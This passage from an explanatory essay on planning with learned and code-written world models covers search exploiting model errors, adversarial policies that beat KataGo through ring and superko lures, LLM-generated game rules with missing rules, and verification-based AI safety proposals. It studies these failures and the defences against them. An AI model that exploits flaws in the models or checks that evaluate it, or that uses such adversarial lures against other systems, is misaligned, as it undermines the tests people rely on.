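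The cause on Wall was a fault in the data. In the training images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. The planner then found plans with oversized actions that worked only at the wrong rate. After the researchers corrected the positions and retrained the model, the final plans solved 82% of the problems. Wall is therefore weak evidence about how badly search exploits a model trained on clean data, but better evidence that an optimizer can find a flaw that ordinary testing missed.

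### Reading the actions back

The model's own outputs were almost no help in predicting which plans would fail. When one failing plan and one successful plan were picked at random, the failing plan had the higher predicted cost 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, compared with 50% by chance. Measuring how far the predicted end was from the training data worked no better, because the failing plans led to predicted scenes that looked realistic. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37% on Wall but did not change it on Cube.

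Tian and colleagues instead checked whether a plan agreed with its own prediction. They trained a small network to look at two successive hidden states and work out what action had led from one to the other. During planning, it does this for every predicted step, and the planner adds a penalty for any mismatch with the planned actions:

```
new cost  =  predicted cost  +  λ × average squared mismatch
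```

These models predict one hidden state for every five actions, and many sequences of five lead to the same place. For example, moving left and then right ends where moving right and then left does. The network therefore recovers only the sum of the five actions. An earlier method that tried to recover each action separately reached 64% on Wall.

With the sum, the final plans solved 76% of the problems on Wall instead of 39%, without retraining the world model. On Cube, success rose from 64% to 79%. The check added at most 3.1% to the planning time. On Wall, it also beat stopping CEM at its best iteration (56%) and penalizing disagreement among five models (61%).

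The check does not help where the planner already solves the problems without it. On PointMaze, success dropped from 100% to 92% with the check. Replanning also removes much of the need for it. The standard procedure on Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, carries out the plan and plans again. CEM reached 88% this way after two plans, compared with 89% with the check. But on Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81% with replanning.

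A similar check might reject good plans in MuZero. Value equivalence allows two actions to lead to the same hidden state, as "left" and "right" did in the corridor with the vase. When that happens, no network could tell from the states which action was taken.

### What protects MuZero?

CEM has far more opportunity to exploit a model's errors than MuZero's search does. CEM compares 9,000 complete sequences of actions per plan, whereas MuZero makes 50 passes per move in Atari and 800 in board games. CEM can combine continuous movements in any way, has no policy prior, and keeps whichever sequences look best. MuZero chooses from a fixed list of actions and averages the values below each one, so a single position that the model overrates by 3 adds only 0.03 to an average over 100 passes. Averaging does not help if the model overrates every position in that part of the tree.

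The policy prior gives more protection because, as He and colleagues found, it keeps the search near actions that the model predicts well. This protection weakens as the search gets longer. Suppose the favourite action has a value of 0.6 on MuZero's scale from 0 to 1, and a rival has a prior of 1%. Under the selection formula, the rival gets its first visit only after about 2,200 passes. An 800-pass search would never reach the rival, so overrating it would have no effect, but in a 10,000-pass search the same error could decide the move. This may partly explain why the Breakout and Ms. Pacman programs of Guei and colleagues played worse with thousands of passes. They tentatively attribute the decline to accumulated errors in the unrolled values.

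Learning from the results of its own play also protects MuZero. If the search picks a move because the model overrates it, MuZero plays the move, gets a worse result than the model predicted, and trains on that result to correct the error. The models that Tian and colleagues tested had learned from fixed recordings, so their errors were not corrected in this way.

This protection corrects overrated moves much better than underrated ones, because MuZero rarely plays a move that looks bad. It does not correct errors deep in the search tree if games never reach those positions, and it stops when training stops. It also requires an environment where a bad plan does little damage, such as a video game rather than an intensive care unit.

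*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that MuZero is particularly vulnerable to model errors when it learns only from recordings, because it relies on a single model and does not estimate how uncertain its predictions are. The paper's own method searches with a group of models. It outperformed a MuZero-style program, although the paper suggests that program may also have suffered from having to learn its model and its policy at the same time.

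### Tree search that tracks uncertainty

A search could also take into account how uncertain the model's predictions are along a branch. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to do this for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data rather than from chance events such as dice rolls.

Their program estimates the variance of each predicted reward and value, for example from how often the agent has visited similar situations. When a pass returns up the tree, it carries this variance along with the value:

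```
variance here  =  variance of the reward  +  γ² × variance of what follows
```

The search turns each variance into a standard deviation and averages these over the passes through an action to get σ. When it chooses a branch, it adds β × σ to the action's value. A positive β steers the search toward uncertain branches, which is useful for exploring, while a negative β steers it away from them.

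In the example with the familiar plan, the best of 100 unfamiliar plans looked worth about 10.5, with a σ of 1. Setting β = −1 lowers its score to 9.5, so the planner correctly prefers the familiar plan, which scores 10. But the best of 1,000 unfamiliar plans looks worth about 11.2. It still scores 10.2 after the same deduction, so the planner wrongly chooses it. The deduction therefore has to be larger when the planner compares more plans.

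Oren and colleagues tested only the exploring version. In one task, the system had to write code in a language with a single instruction and earned a reward only for a correct program. AlphaZero with the new search found a solution to the harder of two problems after far fewer attempts than ordinary AlphaZero. In Deep Sea, a grid with one distant reward, AlphaZero and MuZero with the new search solved mazes that the standard versions practically could not. Oren and colleagues also propose a negative β for learning from recordings but report no experiment with it, so it is still unknown whether this search would reduce model exploitation.

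It would depend on the uncertainty estimates. A count of past visits can flag an unfamiliar situation, but the fault in the Wall data affected familiar ones. All five models had learned from the same wrong positions, which probably explains why penalizing their disagreement only partly solved the problem.

### KataGo, an exact engine with wrong judgement

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains by self-play and searches with exact rules, as AlphaZero does. If exact rules were enough to stop a search from relying on false predictions, KataGo should be very hard to exploit.

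Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its training took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that made 4,096 search passes per move and was far above human strength. Amateurs could beat the opponent, so it was not good at Go in general.

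The adversarial program won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

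These are errors in value, where the position in the tree is right but the estimate of who is winning is wrong. An error in the rules produces a wrong next position, set of legal moves, reward or ending. More search affects the two differently. With exact rules, a search that goes deep enough reaches the capture, and the engine removes the stones from the board. The opponent's win rate fell as KataGo searched more, to 82% with a million passes and 72% with ten million, though each figure comes from only 50 games. With a learned model, as Oren and colleagues point out, a longer search converges on the best plan *in the model*, which can be arbitrarily bad in reality.

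Ten million passes take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so search alone was not a practical defence. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings, and the original attack almost stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further, and it won 47% of games against the retrained KataGo at 4,096 passes per move.

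Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence for longer and tried two others. All three failed against newly trained opponents, even with 65,536 passes per move:

- After another year of training on hand-made positions, KataGo lost 56% of its games.
- After nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other in turn, the defender lost 42%.
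- A new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's network, lost 78%.

The defences did make attacks require more compute. One new opponent won 81% of games against the second defender at 512 passes, but only 4% at 4,096.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the underlying problem. KataGo's developer similarly says in a comment under *Beyond the Board* that rings of this kind are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn the many ways they can arise. MuZero also learns Go by self-play, which corrects only the mistakes exposed in its own games, so it probably has similar blind spots.

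Another attack on KataGo directly involves superko, a rule that forbids repeating an earlier position. The opponent lures KataGo into needlessly giving away two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but superko forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. The engine enforces superko, and the network receives a grid marking the moves that superko forbids. Yet KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when the superko rule changed.

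The attack won 91% of games at 512 passes, but against longer searches it worked less well than the ring attacks. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, where the engine leaves the recapture off the list of legal moves. MuZero's search has no such list below the root. If its dynamics function carried out the forbidden recapture, the search would evaluate positions that cannot arise, and extra passes would not reveal the mistake.

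## Can the rules be written down again, by machine, and checked?

MuZero learns a model from play, so its designers do not have to write a rules engine. Since 2024, researchers have also tried having a language model write the engine. The result, which they call a code world model, is an ordinary program with functions for the legal actions, the next state and the end of the game. MCTS can search over it just as AlphaZero searched over hand-written rules. Language models make mistakes, so the program has to pass tests before a search relies on it.

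### From a rulebook to a program

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in plain English and records of five randomly played games. Gemini then wrote a Python program that returns the legal actions, the next state, the rewards, what each player can see, and the odds of chance events such as dice rolls.

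The researchers' software turned every recorded move into tests. For the three-in-a-row game in the first section, one test would give the program the board before Black's winning move on square 9 and check that it returns the right board, ends the game and scores a win for Black. When a test failed, Gemini received the error message and revised the program. The software kept several versions and favoured those that passed many tests or had been through few revisions. It stopped when a version passed every test or after 500 calls to Gemini.

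The finished program then replaced the true rules inside a search that ran 1,000 passes per move. The search had no trained network. It evaluated each new position with either ten random playouts or a scoring function that Gemini had also written. The scoring function helped in only two of the ten games tested.

### Results in ten games

Both players can see everything in five of the ten games, and some information is hidden in the other five. Lehrach and colleagues invented four of the ten, so Gemini could not have seen their code. They checked each program on 10,000 moves from new games. They then had a search using the program play against Gemini choosing moves directly, and against the same search using the true rules. The table gives the share of games won, with 100 games in each seat.

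| Game | New moves predicted correctly | Wins against Gemini (first / second) | Wins against search with true rules (first / second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5% / 0%, the rest drawn | All drawn |
| Connect Four | 100% | 100% / 100% | 69% / 28% |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 100% | 89% / 93% | 88% / 37% |
| Generalized chess | 100% | 100% / 100% | 18% / 49% |
| Backgammon | 99.93% | 100% / 100% | 8% / 7% |
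| Quadranto (hidden information) | 100% | 91% / 75% | 6% / 11%, most drawn |
| Hand of War (hidden information) | 98.1% | 35% / 33% | 20% / 31% |

Some of the wins against Gemini are weak evidence about planning. The players did not get a list of legal moves, and Gemini forfeited all 200 games of backgammon and 189 of 200 games of generalized chess by failing to make a valid move. The Connect Four wins are better evidence, because only three of the 200 were forfeits.

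The code did about as well as the search with true rules when they played each other at Connect Four and generalized chess, as an exact copy should, but it lost 185 of 200 games of backgammon. Lehrach and colleagues write that neither program clearly won any of the fully visible games, but their results table contradicts this. The backgammon code got about seven moves in 10,000 wrong. A search that examines a thousand new positions per move, with playouts from each, would run into such errors constantly, which may explain the defeats.

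### Hidden cards

Card games hide some information from each player, so Gemini also wrote a function that takes a player's observations and generates a complete history of deals and moves that fits them. The tests run this history through the program and check that it produces the same observations. The search then starts its passes from many such histories.

This worked well in a bargaining game, where the program averaged 8.9 points to Gemini's 3.3 when moving first and 8.8 to 4.7 when moving second. It failed in gin rummy, where the code still predicted only about 75% of new moves correctly after 500 calls. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the game's multi-stage scoring caused the errors. The program beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited 199 of the 200 games. Against the search that used the true rules, the program forfeited 188 of 200 games because its faulty code led it to make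 invalid moves. The same problem contributed to its poor result in Hand of War, where 50 of its 118 losses to Gemini were forfeits.

In these tests, the recorded games revealed the hidden cards afterwards. Lehrach and colleagues also tried a stricter version in which the recordings contained only what one player had seen. In gin rummy, the function that guesses histories then passed 10% of its tests on new games. In the other four games, the program still matched or beat Gemini, and in Hand of War it improved to 95 wins and 67 losses. The researchers suggest that Gemini could invent a simpler state. Such a program is readable, but its variables, like MuZero's hidden states, need not correspond to the real state of the game.

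### Smaller language models

Writing these programs took a leading model and, for the harder games, many rounds of correction. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write the code in one attempt. They first trained it on correct programs for 23 games, then rewarded it for programs that passed automatic checks.

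On seven other games, the small model's average score on the checks rose from 47.3% to 53.2%, compared with 66.7% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Most of the points came from code that ran and had the right functions. On the checks that the code followed the game's rules, its score rose from 8.5% to 14.4%, compared with 33.8% for GPT-4o. Every model scored at or near zero on the rules of gin rummy.

Serapio and colleagues did not test whether a search could play well with these programs. The rule checks also relied on sample games written by another language model, and those games may contain mistakes.

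### What readable code restores

With a code world model, a designer can again print any node of the search tree as a board, check for the queen with one line of code, and cut every branch where the queen is lost. To ban castling, the designer deletes the lines that allow it. The next search applies the new rule at every depth, with no retraining. The tests must be updated too, since recorded games with castling would now fail.

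Machine-written rules restore the guarantee of legal moves only as far as the code is correct, as gin rummy shows. A programmer can again test the code by counting legal sequences of moves, but needs a trusted count to compare with. Wrong rules are also easier to find by reading the code than missing ones, because a missing rule has no line to check.

### A rule that the tests never saw

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a missing rule in the generalized chess game that Lehrach and colleagues invented. Two armies fight on a 5-by-5 board, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals survive 100 moves, counting each player's moves separately, the player with more pieces wins.

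This rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players, who usually lose a general early. Aguilar Martín estimates that it decides about half of the games between programs that search. Other measurements in the same paper suggest a smaller share, since only 28% to 43% of such games lasted 100 moves.

To isolate the effect of the omission, Aguilar Martín used a hand-written copy of the game that lacked only this rule. A search using this copy played 2,400 games against the same search using the full rules, each making 600 passes per move. It scored 0.404, counting a draw as half a win. In another 2,400 games, two searches with the full rules gave a baseline of 0.495. The difference of 0.091 is much too large to be due to chance.

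The incomplete rules were correct for more than 98% of the positions the search visited, but the errors occurred in positions where games were decided.

The language model GPT-5.4-mini produced the same fault. Aguilar Martín gave it the rules without the extra one 20 times, each time with about 40 random games as tests. Nine of the 20 programs it wrote passed every test, and in all nine cases the missing rule had not decided any of the test games. These nine programs scored 0.345 against a baseline of 0.499, worse than the hand-written copy, perhaps because they contained other errors too. When the model received the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and scored 0.471.

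Random tests are often good enough. In small games with complete rules, Aguilar Martín found almost no difference between a program's accuracy on the tests and on the positions its search visited. For tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable positions found no error that could affect the search. But random tests can miss errors in situations that good players reach regularly and random players almost never reach.

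### How many test games are enough?

Aguilar Martín expresses the danger as a formula:

```
danger  =  play cost × (1 − rarity)^N
```

The play cost is how much the win rate drops when the rule is missing, here 0.091. The rarity is the chance that the rule decides a random game, and N is the number of independent random games in the tests. Each game misses the rule with probability 1 − rarity, so all N miss it with probability (1 − rarity)^N. With a rarity of 0.025:

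| Test games (N) | Chance that the tests miss the rule | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 0.055 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.0006 |

A designer would need 182 games for a 99% chance of seeing this rule, and about ten times as many for a rule ten times rarer. A set of five recorded games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, would miss it 88% of the time, so their programs depended heavily on the written rules being complete.

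The probability of a miss can be calculated exactly, but the resulting loss in performance usually has to be measured. Aguilar Martín proved an upper limit on this loss. If two copies of a program use the same random numbers, one with the right rules and one with the wrong ones, they behave identically until the search first reaches a case that the wrong rules get wrong. The loss in performance therefore cannot be larger than the chance of reaching such a case during a game.

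### Why more examples did not help

Aguilar Martín gave two GPT-5.4 models the incomplete rules and 40, 120 or 200 recorded games, with new games at each revision. None of the 120 resulting programs included the missing rule, although the formula assumes that a rule that shows up in the tests will end up in the code. With 200 games, the tests rejected every program by the larger model, so they detected the fault, but the model did not repair it.

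Aguilar Martín suspected that the error messages were to blame because they did not show the correct result, so he added it and ran 12 more attempts. The new messages showed when a position should have been a win but the model's code had returned a draw. All 12 programs still lacked the rule, so the messages do not explain the failure. Nine of the programs got nearly everything else right. When the written rules included the missing sentence, the model coded the rule correctly on the first attempt.

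Aguilar Martín concludes that the models translate rules rather than infer them. In one attempt, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet detected the mismatch but concluded that its code already matched the specification. That reading is defensible because the instructions didn't say whether to trust the rules or the records when they disagreed. The result covers one rule, and the main experiments used models from March 2026. Aguilar Martín says stronger models may infer the rule. Even with the models tested, a person who read the failed tests could have added the missing sentence.

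Testing the model on positions the search reaches is more efficient than adding random games. Aguilar Martín showed this with Beacon, a small game in which players must survive a series of moves and then guess each other's hidden type. Random players almost never reach the guess. A hand-written model that always got the guess wrong passed 2,000 random test games without an error, then lost all 1,200 of its real games. Replacing one random test game with one played by a competent search exposed the fault. But that search used the true rules, and a designer who already has rules that a search can use does not need a code world model.

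### Guaranteed safe AI

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference on AI safety, defines verification as checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation as checking whether the specification and the system meet people's needs. A program that follows an incomplete rulebook can pass verification but fail validation.

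Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to make verification much stronger than a set of tests. Their approach has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

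For the robot that heats a pan of wax, the world model would describe how the wax heats up and cools down. The specification might require the wax to stay below 72°C in 99.9% of runs. The verifier would have to show that the robot's controller meets this specification in every situation the model allows. The controller could remain an unreadable neural network.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

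| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully checked |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
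| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

MuZero's learned model fits level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues place models written by language models at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check them. They name predictive accuracy as a main difficulty. Level 5 suits simple limits on the system itself, such as a rule that a controller never requests more than a certain voltage.

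### Can anyone build such a model?

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by first noting that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe under it stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 98% for 20 steps but 37% for 1,000, so a long plan needs a very accurate model.

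They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This does not follow for models that people can check, because MuZero plans well with a model that nobody can read. Finally, they answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not make them true.

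*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal against critics, in particular Andrew Dickson, who wrote an essay on the limits of formal verification, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Dickson objected that supporters promise failure rates of 0% for complex software in the physical world. Martinez Suñe answered that the specification can be a probability of harm, so the approach does not depend on a zero failure rate.

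The dispute over human behaviour is harder to settle. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier then has to prove safety in every case. A commenter on the reply to critics called it "risible" to claim that such lists can be complete and still useful. Another asked how anyone would produce one for human psychology. If the list leaves out something people do, the proof does not cover it, but if it includes every possible movement, a robot can hardly move near a person. A complete and useful list may be possible for a slow robot that stops when someone comes near, but probably not for a chatbot that talks to millions of people.

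### What the British programme produced

Dalrymple worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. The plan had three parts: a language and platform for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to help experts build the models, and applications.

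The machine-learning part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme changed most. The programme's page lists a planned award of £18 million to a non-profit, after a first phase in which up to five teams spent three and a half months on proposals. According to ARIA's call for applications, the work was due to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA stopped the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed (ARIA, 2025). It now expected ordinary progress in leading AI models to supply many of the abilities the team would have developed.

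ARIA moved its effort to the language and platform. In a 2026 update on its *Safeguarded AI* page, it announced that the applications would focus on cybersecurity and that the programme would turn its tools into "open, usable infrastructure". Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, that the original aim was to demonstrate real economic impact in business and safety-critical fields. ARIA says success still depends on showing that a gatekeeper works in such a field.

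Cybersecurity is a sensible place to try the proposal. Software runs on exactly defined instructions, so a model of it can be as exact as a rules engine for chess. One commenter on the reply to critics dismissed most of the proposal as immature but thought it could help in cybersecurity. Success there would be weaker evidence that the proposal could work in fields that involve patients, traffic or weather.

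### Verified code outside games

The nearest working examples outside games are much simpler. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the company Quome, used a 7-billion-parameter language model to write small simulators from plain-language rules. One tracked a software team's unfinished work and bugs, another a shared orchard, and a third a queue of patients whose condition could worsen.

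The finished programs matched hand-written versions exactly in all 24 test runs of 20 steps. When the same language model predicted each next state directly, it made at least one error in every run. The code ran at about 15,000 steps per second, compared with one step every three seconds for direct prediction. A search of 800 steps would therefore take about 0.05 seconds with the code and 42 minutes with direct prediction. Schwoebel and colleagues did not compare their programs with a trained model like MuZero's, so the results show an advantage for code only over a small language model's direct predictions and some simple trained networks.

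"Verified" also has a narrow meaning here. A program passes if it runs and never breaks certain stated conditions, such as that a queue's length cannot be negative. In some tests, a second language model also compares the program with the written rules. With a weaker model of 3 billion parameters, every program passed these checks, but none was correct in all cases.

Schwoebel and colleagues also used such programs to produce training data. They invented medical specialties, each with its own links between symptoms and diseases, and trained language models on the simulated patients. The smallest model's accuracy on new specialties rose from 37% to 66%. In a harder version, they replaced correct diagnoses with plausible wrong ones, and accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong diagnoses grew. A simulator with a wrong rule would do similar damage, and training would not reveal the error.

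These methods suit problems where someone can list the relevant variables and state the rules, such as stock control, scheduling and simple queues. A language model can now write a readable rules engine for such problems in minutes. The methods do not help where nobody knows the rules, as with a patient's response to a drug. Schwoebel and colleagues also do not address how to get the variables from a camera image. A program for the pan of wax could calculate exactly how the temperature will rise, but it would need the present temperature, which an ordinary camera does not show.
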